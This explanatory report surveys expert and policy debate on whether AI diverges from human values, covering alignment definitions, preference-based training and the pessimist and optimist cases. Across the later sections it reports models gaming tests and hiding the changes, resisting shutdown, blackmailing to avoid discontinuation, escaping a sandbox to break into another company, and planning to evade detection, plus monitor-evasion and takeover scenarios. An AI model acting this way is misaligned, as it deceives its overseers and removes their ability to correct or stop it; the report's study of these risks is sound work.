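# Is AI development moving away from human values? How experts and policymakers have answered

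## What the question asks

AI alignment is the degree to which an artificial intelligence system does what its developers, its users or the people it affects intend or value. It is also the name of a research field, which began with worries about machines far more capable than any that existed and now also covers the chatbots people use at work and at home. Outside the field, people usually raise the subject by asking more broadly whether AI development is moving away from human values. They want to know how much the actions of AI systems and AI companies differ from what people care about, and whether the difference is growing.

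That distance (the gap, for short) can run between several different pairs of things. A lawyer whose chatbot invents a court case has found a gap, and so has a voter who thinks companies are building machines nobody asked for, yet a fix for the lawyer's problem would do nothing for the voter's. The question mixes at least four comparisons. (A model, here, is the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot.)

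1. A model against its instructions: does it do what the person directing it asked for?
2. A model against its developer's published principles: several AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and a model may or may not live up to them.
3. Those principles against the values of the people affected, including people who never touch the product.
4. The industry's course against what the public wants: which kinds of AI companies build, how fast, for whom and under whose control.

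Engineers can test whether a model follows an instruction or a published document, but no test of the model will show whether people should agree with the document or whether the industry should be building that kind of product.

### Where the question comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), long before it was called alignment. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, checkers programs could already beat the people who had written them. Wiener concluded that a machine can escape its maker's effective control without being more intelligent than its maker. He worried about machines that act quickly and follow their instructions literally. A bottle factory set to maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener wrote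 that if a machine is too fast to interrupt, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In his examples, "we" refers to one factory owner or one country preparing for war.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) restated the problem in terms of the utility function, the formula by which a machine ranks outcomes. In a passage that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, he warned that this formula may not match the values of the human race, which are "(at best) very difficult to pin down". *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017) reports that Russell likes to compare the situation to the story of King Midas, who wanted to be rich and asked that everything he touched turn to gold. The king got exactly what he asked for, and his food and family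 turned to gold too.

In 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California turned the idea into a formal principle. The tenth of the 23 entries in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), headed Value Alignment, calls for highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". According to the institute, a non-profit, at least 90% of the participants supported each principle. Some who signed still objected to the wording. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told Conn that "assured" was too strong, because some of what people care about is innate and machine learning may never capture it. Toby Walsh, another researcher, wanted to remove "highly", because even systems with little autonomy should respect human values. Other entries concern the conduct of the industry rather than a model's goals,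 so a perfectly obedient model would not satisfy them. The fifth calls for rival teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and the fifteenth calls for the wealth that AI creates to be shared broadly.

Russell prefers to avoid the word "values". In his 2019 book, which Gardels quotes at length in *Human-Compatible AI*, he explains that by "values" he means only how desirable a person finds a thing, "anything from pizza to paradise", and that "preferences" is the safer term. He wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer while remaining uncertain about the answer. He thinks installing a set of values in machines would be a mistake, because a small error in those values could be catastrophic.

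### Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind asks, among other questions, whether preferences can do that job. He divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to build values into a system so that it acts on them reliably, and a normative part, which values to build in. He sets out six possible targets for the normative part.

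| Target | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means it to do |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows that he or she prefers |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed |
| Interests or well-being | What is best for the user, objectively speaking |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this |

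A system that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened with King Midas's wish. The modern version is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated measure of a task while defeating the task's purpose. A system that understands what people intend does better, but people can intend foolish or cruel things.

Gabriel spends most effort on revealed preferences, because behaviour is easy to observe and economists have long worked with it. One difficulty is technical. Many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour, so nobody can identify the right one without contested assumptions about how rational people are. The moral difficulties are more serious. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or giving far too little weight to the future. They also have preferences about how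 others should live, some of them malicious. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen on people who have had so little that they have stopped hoping for more, and a system that served their stated wants would leave them deprived.

An AI could follow the preferences its user would have if they were rational and well informed. This would remove mistakes, but a rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Interests seem a firmer basis, since most people agree that health, security, education and friendship make a life go better. Yet stealing may be in a person's interest and still be wrong, and a list of interests does not settle whose should give way when they conflict. Gabriel therefore settles on values, which are roughly beliefs about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. He sees the task as finding fair principles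 that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, and does not think anyone needs to find the one true morality before building AI.

His definition of values has been criticized as too vague to work with. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) instead proposes "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". A nurse who takes the night shift for the extra pay is using an instrumental criterion, but if she takes it to be home when her children wake, she is choosing by something she values for its own sake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about values but a poor substitute for them. This report uses "values" to mean the things people hold to be good or bad in themselves and choose by, and treats a click or a purchase as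 evidence of them.

Most of this discussion is still about one person and one machine. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment researchers have also tended to focus on a single operator whose wishes the system should serve. When more people are involved, the problem becomes political, because somebody has to decide on principles for everyone else.

### How developers train a model

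The industry's usual methods rely on preferences, the target about which Gabriel had the most doubts. A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well how an unfinished passage continues. Such a model can continue an insult as smoothly as a recipe, and Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that skill at prediction does not make a model useful or safe.

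Developers then steer the model with a second round of training. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The developers use many of these choices to fit a reward function, a formula that scores answers roughly as the raters would, and then adjust the model's parameters so that its answers score higher. Some methods skip the reward function and train the model directly on the pairs. In others, a second model picks the better answer, sometimes using principles the developer has written down.

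Human values reach the model through the choices of the raters and the staff who decide what the raters should look for. Smart and colleagues quote researchers who trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in this way. The researchers acknowledged that their procedure matched the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values in any broader sense.

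### What researchers still disagree about

Three papers from 2026 show how unsettled the term remains. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find that it covers three separate ideals. Task reliability means that a system does what people want it to do. Social judiciousness means that its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. Takeover avoidance means that no powerful system ends up pursuing its own aims against human interests. Work on one ideal can set back another. Training a model to invent fewer facts addresses concerns about misinformation, but it also makes the model more capable, which may worry researchers focused on takeover because the model could be better equipped to deceive its overseers. They concede that some measures serve more than one ideal. Filtering the training data, for example, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance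 while doing little harm to task reliability. Their argument establishes that the ideals can conflict but gives little indication of how often they do, which they leave to future experiments.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the principal-agent problem from economics to AI. The problem arises when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent), who may not carry it out as the principal would wish. He argues that this can go wrong with AI in three ways: the system's objective may be a bad stand-in for the real goal, the people in charge may be unable to see or check what the system is doing, and the people with a stake in it may want different things. Predictive policing shows all three. Software meant to reduce crime learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have been more than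 where crime happens, so it sends officers back to the same streets, where they make more arrests. The residents bear the consequences and have the least chance to correct the system. On this account, a system is always aligned for somebody, and the question is whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

LaCroix also hypothesizes that alignment should get harder as models become more general, spread into more settings and affect a wider variety of people. He presents this as a claim about structure, not a theorem. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its goal is narrow and few people have a direct stake in it. A general-purpose chatbot would be among the hardest systems to align, but only measurements could show whether developers' efforts are keeping up with the difficulty or the gap is growing.

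Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers to find out what alignment researchers mean by values, scoring each paper on a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. Nine in ten nevertheless treated values as measurable.

These percentages could change with a different sample or different annotators. The reviewers drew their sample from works that cite four well-known papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so it leans towards research that works with preferences. The annotators agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values at all, which is only weak agreement after correcting for chance. The broad finding is that a good deal of research on aligning AI with human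 values doesn't say what those values are or whose they might be. This is harder to dismiss, because it fits the training methods developers use.

### One chatbot, four comparisons

Suppose that a company builds a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner, and trains it to lengthen conversations. Sessions go from 20 minutes on average to 35. Measured against its developer's instructions, the model is a success. (A user who asked it to send her to bed at eleven might disagree, which is LaCroix's point about alignment being for somebody.)

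The company has also published principles promising that the companion will respect people's time and never manipulate them. But whenever a user says goodbye, the chatbot brings up something sad or leaves a story half told. Nobody at the company programmed this behaviour; the model learned it in training because it keeps users talking. The model now follows its instructions but breaks the company's published principles.

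A company could fix this and still have a problem with the principles themselves. For example, they might allow the chatbot to tell a lonely man that it loves him, as long as he enjoys hearing it. Under that rule, only the contented user counts. The company never consulted his wife or the parents of the fifteen-year-olds who use the product, and a year later he might wish he had spent those evenings with friends. Even if the chatbot followed these principles faithfully, many of the people affected would reject them.

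Finally, suppose all these faults were fixed, but companions remained the most profitable use of language models, so half the industry built them. If most of the public preferred to see that money and talent go into medicine, or didn't want companies to sell artificial friends at all, the industry's direction would differ from what the public wants even though each chatbot behaved perfectly.

The chatbot is invented, but recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see next on a website, show a similar pattern. Jha and colleagues describe systems that maximise clicks, as their designers intended, but that critics fear also cause addiction or polarisation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a related point about pursuing "engagement": people click on things that neither benefit them nor reflect what they value.

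The comparisons can also conflict. If an AI companion trained to keep users talking let them go to bed instead, it would follow its instructions less closely but serve its users better, and a single score for "alignment" could not show both.

### What counts as a sign

Most public evidence about the gap consists of incidents, surveys and company statements. Such evidence is useful only if it would look different when the gap is wide than when it is narrow. Angry posts about the companion chatbot fail this test because any product with millions of users attracts some.

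Weighing an observation requires three pieces of information: the number of occasions on which the thing could have happened, a baseline (such as last year's figure, a rival product or what a human would do in the same position), and which of the four gaps the observation is supposed to measure. Suppose the companion's maker received 300 complaints last year over 3 million conversations and 500 this year over 10 million. Complaints rose by two thirds, but the rate halved, from one in 10,000 conversations to one in 20,000. The change in the rate reflects a change in the product only if users complain as readily as before, and it doesn't measure whether the public wants artificial friends.

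The choice of what to measure matters as much as the calculation. Salivio (2026), in *AI Values Institute warns on AI value alignment gap*, reports a white paper's complaint that organisations measure AI's outputs when they should measure its outcomes. For the companion chatbot, minutes of conversation are an output, while whether users are less lonely a year later is an outcome, which costs far more to find out.

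A claim that the gap is growing also needs at least two measurements, taken in the same way at different times. Even then, what people want may have changed between measurements. If people get used to AI companions and come to expect less from friends, they will report more satisfaction in surveys and the measured gap will shrink, even though the chatbots have not improved. Sen's point about adapted preferences applies here too, and is a reason to look at how people's lives are going as well as at what they say they want.

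## The case that the gap is wide and growing

The most worried people in the field think AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to make them share human aims. Some of them helped invent the methods companies use to train chatbots today. They mostly discuss the first of the four comparisons, between what a model does and what it is instructed to do, but they expect the consequences to affect everyone. Their argument has four premises.

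1. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, because nobody can measure the thing itself.
2. The harder the training pushes, the more likely it is to find the places where the stand-in and the real aim part.
3. Capable systems pursue intermediate goals, such as access and resources, because these help with almost any final goal.
4. Oversight weakens as systems outstrip the people who oversee them.

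Someone who accepts only the first two has reason to expect unreliable products. They would also have to accept the last two to expect loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them.

### When the score and the aim part

The first premise largely describes what developers already do. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes to earn more. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian report on an analysis by Bengio, says developers now use it widely to train models to reason at length before answering, to train agents (systems that operate software tools and act on the outside world), and to encourage behaviour that human evaluators approve of. In every case the reward depends on what an evaluator or an automatic checker can detect.

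Suppose a company trains an agent to repair faulty software and scores each repair by how many of ten tests the program then passes. During training, the agent finds two policies, or rules for choosing what to do. The honest policy fixes most of the fault, so eight tests pass, and the repair is worth 8 to the customer. The gaming policy rewrites the tests so that all ten pass, but the program still crashes and the repair is worth 2.

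| Policy | True value | Measured score | Error in the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Gaming | 2 | 10 | +8 |

Training compares only the scores, so the gaming policy wins by 2 points even though the customer loses 6 points of value. This can happen without malice, and even with a measure that is sound in the ordinary sense. An auditor who checked the scores against a hundred honest repairs would find that they agreed every time, because the error appears only once the agent can rewrite tests.

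The second premise is that stronger training can widen the gap between score and true value. Suppose there is also a clumsy policy, with a score and a true value of 5. A weak training process that discovers only the clumsy and honest policies will move from the first to the second, raising both score and true value from 5 to 8. A stronger process goes on to discover the gaming policy, which raises the score to 10 but lowers the true value to 2. A developer who watches only the score sees steady progress. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it the target.

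Researchers have seen this curve outside invented examples. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation first improved a system's performance on a more trusted measure and then reduced it. He also cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that optimising a stand-in reward can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold. The test-rewriting agent has real counterparts too. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, told Persuasion about users whose coding model changed the tests instead of solving the problem. When they complained, the model admitted the mistake, then did the same thing again and hid the change. Soares takes this as a sign that the model in some sense knows what its users want and does something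 else. The reports show that this behaviour occurs, but not how common it is, because they don't count the times the model repaired the code properly.

A model may learn the wrong goal even when the reward measures the right thing, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. If the cheapest invoice in an agent's training data was always the correct one, the agent could learn to pick the cheapest as easily as to pick the correct one, and nobody would notice until the two differed.

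So the first premise is observed fact, and so is a modest version of the second, that strong optimisation sometimes makes the score diverge from the aim. Bengio goes further in *رفض الاستسلام الأعمى لأنظمة ذكاء اصطناعي مستقلة*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan whose title rejects blind surrender to autonomous AI. He calls misaligned goals an inevitable result of reinforcement learning, and says greater capability may make the problem worse because a more capable system is better at achieving the wrong goal. The proof that Großmann cites supports only the weaker claim that misalignment can happen. *Alignment will happen by default* objects that developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning, yet the resulting models still come across as nice and rather naive.

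If the second premise were false, and harder training kept systems close to what people meant, the argument would no longer link capability to danger. If the premise is true only some of the time, developers have a strong reason to test each new model, but no one can predict from it how a particular model will turn out.

### Access, resources and staying switched on

An AI agent that has to close a company's accounts by Friday cannot do so if somebody turns it off on Thursday, and it will finish sooner with more passwords and computing power. Nobody has to program it to seek these things, because they are useful for nearly every task. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes a note in which Bengio calls staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it "stepping stones toward almost any other goal". Researchers call these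 instrumental goals. Bengio uses words like "tries" and "seeks" as shorthand for behaviour that training has produced, and does not claim that such a system has feelings or human intentions.

Some experiments fit the claim that AI development is moving away from human values. The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes a July 2025 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 and similar models resisted shutdown even when explicitly told to allow it. In a March 2026 study from two University of California campuses, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sometimes cooperated with one another to avoid being shut down.

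The experiments do not show why models resist shutdown, and Bengio offers two explanations. A model may resist because shutdown would interfere with its task, or it may be imitating human writing in which characters fight to stay alive. If the resistance comes from planning, it should grow as models plan better, but imitation need not grow and different training text might reduce it. An experimenter could begin to separate the two explanations by giving a model a task that shutdown would not interrupt and seeing whether it still resisted.

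Accumulating power as a general policy also goes far beyond taking a password to finish a job, which is the kind of behavior people have observed. The idea that future systems will accumulate power this way is an extrapolation from the reasoning about stepping stones, and it assumes that they will keep their goals over long periods and across many tasks.

The economist Daron Acemoglu accepts the earlier premises but seems to doubt the third. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he agrees that companies train models on poor measures, such as user approval and test results, and that this produces cheating, flattery and overconfidence. But he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better, and he recommends simpler measures and narrower products. The third premise matters because a badly trained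 agent is only an expensive nuisance if its owner can turn it off, and the premise implies that the agent may interfere with attempts to do so. Acemoglu's reassurance also depends on better monitoring, while the fourth premise is that monitoring will get worse.

### Checking work that people cannot follow

Suppose the software company from the earlier example hires inspectors, and any fake repair they catch scores 0. If they catch a fraction *p* of the fakes, the gaming policy scores 10 × (1 − *p*) on average. The honest policy still scores 8, so training favours it only if *p* is greater than 0.2. If the inspectors catch a quarter of the fakes, the gaming policy averages 7.5 and training favours honest repairs. If a later version of the agent hides its changes so well that they catch only a tenth, the average rises to 9 and training favours gaming again.

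The company could raise the penalty. If it subtracted 20 points for each fake, inspectors would need to catch only about 7% of them. But the penalty discourages getting caught, which an agent can avoid either by repairing the software honestly or by hiding the fakes better. As part of his case in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them for cheating. Paul Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on raters' choices, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI.

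In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that his own method is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point". Human raters can tell which of two holiday itineraries is better, but few could judge between two designs for a new training algorithm. He expects that people will soon find much of AI development extremely hard to follow, so they will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. Those checkers are products of the same kind of training and may share the faults they are supposed to find.

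The experiments Großmann collects support a limited version of this premise. Developers can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but training against such a monitor can lead the model to conceal its reasoning. Monitoring is also less reliable when agents have evidence of it. Großmann cites mathematical results too, according to which no general procedure can certify that a sufficiently complex system will behave well in every situation. He acknowledges that these results concern the worst case, and developers may still be able to verify a restricted system doing a restricted job.

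The fourth premise is that oversight will keep falling behind, because systems will get better at hiding faults faster than people and their tools get better at finding them. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it (a completed sudoku takes a minute to verify), so an overseer can be less capable than the system and still catch enough fakes. In the example, a catch rate of just over 20% was enough. If the fourth premise is false, training would still favour honest behaviour most of the time, even if the other three premises are true. It may therefore be the premise on which further research could change the conclusion most.

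### Bengio's three conditions

A misaligned goal does no great harm by itself. Bengio told a meeting at the United Nations in September 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), that serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to act. A system with a terrible goal may be unable to act on it without an internet connection, and most of today's chatbots, if their goals are slightly off, lack the capability to pursue them.

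All three conditions have to hold, but they are not independent, and Bengio's point depends on this. A more capable system can find its own way through the defences around it. That way need not be technical, because the system could persuade an employee to let it out. As an invented example, suppose each condition had a one-in-ten chance of holding for some future system. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all three holding would be one in 1,000. If capability always brought a way out with it, the chance would be one in 100, because the third condition would add no protection. Bengio considers it "almost certain" that some AIs will get past human defences if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment.

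This is Bengio's answer to people who regard the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, as computer security failures. Better security addresses only the third condition. He would rather work on the first, and he believes that alignment is solvable. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that gives honest and suitably uncertain answers without pursuing objectives of its own. His forecast is therefore conditional on current training methods, and the harm he describes would not occur if any one of the three conditions failed to hold.

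### What is growing

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but even a 20% cut would leave GPT-5's figure almost fifty times GPT-4's.

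Christiano relies on a different test, in which AI systems attempt real freelance jobs of about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said in November 2026 that systems now completed around 40% of these jobs acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also said AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had seen. He found no evidence that a slowdown would come within four years.

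All of these measures have limits. METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its test has too few long tasks, and the best model it had tested was already at or beyond that length. A system that completes half of the clearly defined tasks in a test may also do worse in an office where nobody has written down what counts as finished. Christiano's comparison in mathematics is his own judgement. Some of the most relevant evidence is private. According to Infobae, Christiano said that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, but could not publish the results.

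A steep rise in capability would not by itself show a growing gap, because the gap also depends on how well the models behave. The evidence on behavior complicates the pessimists' case. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' written specifications. The essay, whose "fake" graphs represent intuitions, still judges the improvement too small to match the higher stakes.

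An AI system can misbehave less often per task and still do more harm overall, just as complaints about the companion chatbot could rise while their rate halved. Suppose an agent's successor misbehaves half as often but performs four times as many tasks, some of them with access to bank accounts. It commits twice as many harmful acts, and the worst of them are more serious. The lower rate matters to someone deciding whether to trust the agent with a single task, but the risk of an irreversible disaster depends on the number of chances for one and how bad the worst outcome could be, both of which have increased.

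"Growing" therefore has two meanings, and the case for alarm is considerably stronger on the second. But even that case compares lengths of tasks with rates of misbehaviour, which have no common unit, so whether alignment is improving fast enough is still a matter of judgement.

### The institute and the insiders

MIRI draws the most drastic conclusion. Its researcher Aaron Scher told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans and "we don't know how to do that safely". Soares explains in Persuasion that developers grow these systems more than they build them. An engineer can point to the line of code that makes an ordinary program do something, but no such line makes a language model rewrite a test. That behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted. On this view, developers cannot choose a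 system's goals and can only reward behaviour and hope that suitable goals come with it.

*The Problem*, the institute's own statement of its case, calls on governments to halt development. A passage that Großmann quotes calls stopping "the only reasonable response" until someone has solved the alignment problem. *The Problem* also lists official warnings, including a report for the US State Department which said that loss of control could threaten human extinction. The list shows that the worry has spread well beyond one institute, but it doesn't independently test the premises.

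MIRI's strongest argument is that people shouldn't make a system more powerful than themselves if they can't tell what its goals are. This argument would be much weaker if researchers learned to reliably identify a model's goals by examining its internals. Großmann shares many of MIRI's doubts about training but objects to waiting for a solution. He regards alignment as a task that no one will ever finish, and argues that even well-aligned systems can do damage once many of them interact.

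Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September 2026. In posts quoted at length in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he claimed that people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He added that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. PBS's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* quotes his forecast of superhuman systems that will "acquire real power and resources", which is the third premise.

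Coxon did not accuse his colleagues of faking their safety work, but he thinks it is inadequate given the pressure around it, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Researchers see the hazard and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thinks private companies should not be making this decision alone, which relates to the fourth comparison, between the industry's course and what the public wants.

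Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He thinks the risk from present models is low, a qualification that NDTV's *AI could kill us all by decade end* includes but most accounts of his reply leave out. He fears a superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

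Christiano published his own account the same month. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) presents it as a change of mind, saying Christiano had long expected gradual progress that people could make safe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year and a 15% risk over the next three. He says these numbers express his beliefs and did not come from a model. In his November lectures he gave no overall figure, but spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years.

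These figures estimate different things. Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within ten years, while Christiano's is for loss of control within three, which he thinks many people might survive. Axios acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can validate such warnings, and reports the suspicion that talk of danger raises a company's valuation and encourages rules that favour the largest firms. That suspicion is more plausible for a chief executive than for Coxon, who left the industry. The statements are good evidence that informed people are sincerely afraid, but weaker evidence that the premises are true, because these people read the same research as everyone else and what they have seen in unreleased models is mostly not public.

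All three also rely on a fifth premise, that AI will soon speed up its own development. According to Common Dreams, Coxon told CNN that the danger could rise sharply as early as 2027 or 2028, once AI systems can do AI research. Christiano thinks six months of fully automated research might produce more progress in algorithms than the industry has made in nearly a decade. He calls the evidence for this very uncertain, and he forecasts that full automation will arrive in anywhere from several months to several years.

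If research does not accelerate in this way, the four premises could still hold, but their consequences would arrive more slowly. Weaker systems would fail first, in ways that people could survive and study. Christiano thinks the risk depends heavily on speed. He compares it to a coin flip if the industry builds AI as fast and as easily as it can, but he doesn't expect that to happen, so he hopes for much better odds.

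## The case that the gap is manageable

Two groups doubt that the gap is as dangerous as Bengio and Christiano fear. Some alignment researchers think models have turned out easier to align than expected. Others, mostly outside alignment research, expect people to keep control of even flawed systems, because institutions adopt new technology slowly and have long experience containing it. Someone can hold either view and reject the other.

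### What models pick up from human writing

In August 2020, *Alignment By Default* estimated about a 10% chance that AI would turn out aligned if developers carried on as they were. Some of the most impressive systems of the time had learned by trial and error. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to instill concern for people through such a process. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that Bengio, Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values.

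Language models now start with some knowledge of human values, because pretraining rewards them for learning what people praise, resent and forgive. For example, a model that has to predict how a story continues will do better if it expects the villagers to be furious with the man who poisoned the well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that the resulting model "understands human values fairly innately now".

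Developers can then steer the model with written principles. Suppose the maker of the companion chatbot adds a rule against making people feel guilty for leaving. The chatbot drafts two farewells, a second model applies the rule and gives a lower score to the one that mentions a long, lonely evening ahead, and training shifts the chatbot towards the other. Nobody has to define guilt in code, because the second model already has some grasp of the concept. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies on the same kind of understanding, since telling a model to be helpful and harmless is useless unless it has some grasp of both words.

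David Dalrymple, who until recently directed an AI safety programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, argues that training a model on human writing first should make alignment easier. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue with Vals in which he uses the pen name davidad, he writes that it would be almost impossibly hard to design rewards that teach goodness to a system with random parameters. A model that has already processed the world's literature has most of the necessary information, he says, so later training only has to push it in roughly the right direction.

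The obvious objection is that an AI could understand values without acting on them, just as a con artist understands trust. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recalls an argument from the forecast *AI 2027* that pretraining brought only "a temporary reprieve". Companies want agents that finish jobs, so after pretraining they train models on coding, hacking and games. That training rewards success at the task, which brings back the problem with stand-in objectives.

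In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso answers with evidence about what models do. He discusses an experiment by Apollo Research, a testing group, in which a model playing a stock trader bought shares on an inside tip after colleagues put it under pressure. He thinks the model had inferred that its bosses wanted the trade but would prefer not to say so. Such behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged it, and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. He also cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who cut a model's lies from 25% to 5% by training it against a lie detector.

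These results support him where the developer has foreseen the misbehaviour and said clearly that it is unwelcome. They are weaker evidence about long tasks in which the agent does something nobody thought to forbid. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The test invited hacking and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, so the incident is a poor guide to how an office assistant will behave. Even so, models trained on a large amount of human writing about ethics broke into another company's computers in pursuit of a test score.

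Garriga-Alonso also says that models readily admit to cheating when asked, and that their written reasoning is largely honest. Astral Codex Ten describes a counterexample from Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test it was taking. Researchers reading its internal state, separately from its written reasoning, found it working out how to avoid detection. This case shows that a model can recognize a rule as a rule and still break it, though not how often this happens.

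### Small steps, and faults made on purpose

For most of the 2010s, many researchers thought alignment had to work the first time, because a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody able to try again. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Garriga-Alonso writes that people can fail many times and learn from each failure. Because new models are expensive to train, improve fairly slowly during training, and have progressed smoothly from one to the next, he doubts that any single model will get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. Faults should therefore appear while systems are still weak enough to correct.

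The best record of models becoming better aligned comes from Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he describes the first models to receive heavy reinforcement learning as alarming. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo during 2025, which he says "didn't age well". By November, Anthropic's newest models behaved far better in automated audits, in which one model sets up a tempting scenario and another judges how the tested model responds. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over the same period. To address behaviour like the blackmail, Anthropic added some example answers, training prompts and data for the reward model, and the rate fell to essentially zero.

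A six-month fall that large is evidence against the idea that harder training must make models worse. But Leike's team measured its own company's models with a tool he calls "very imperfect", and scores can improve because a model recognises that it is being tested. He thinks that effect was small, at least at Anthropic.

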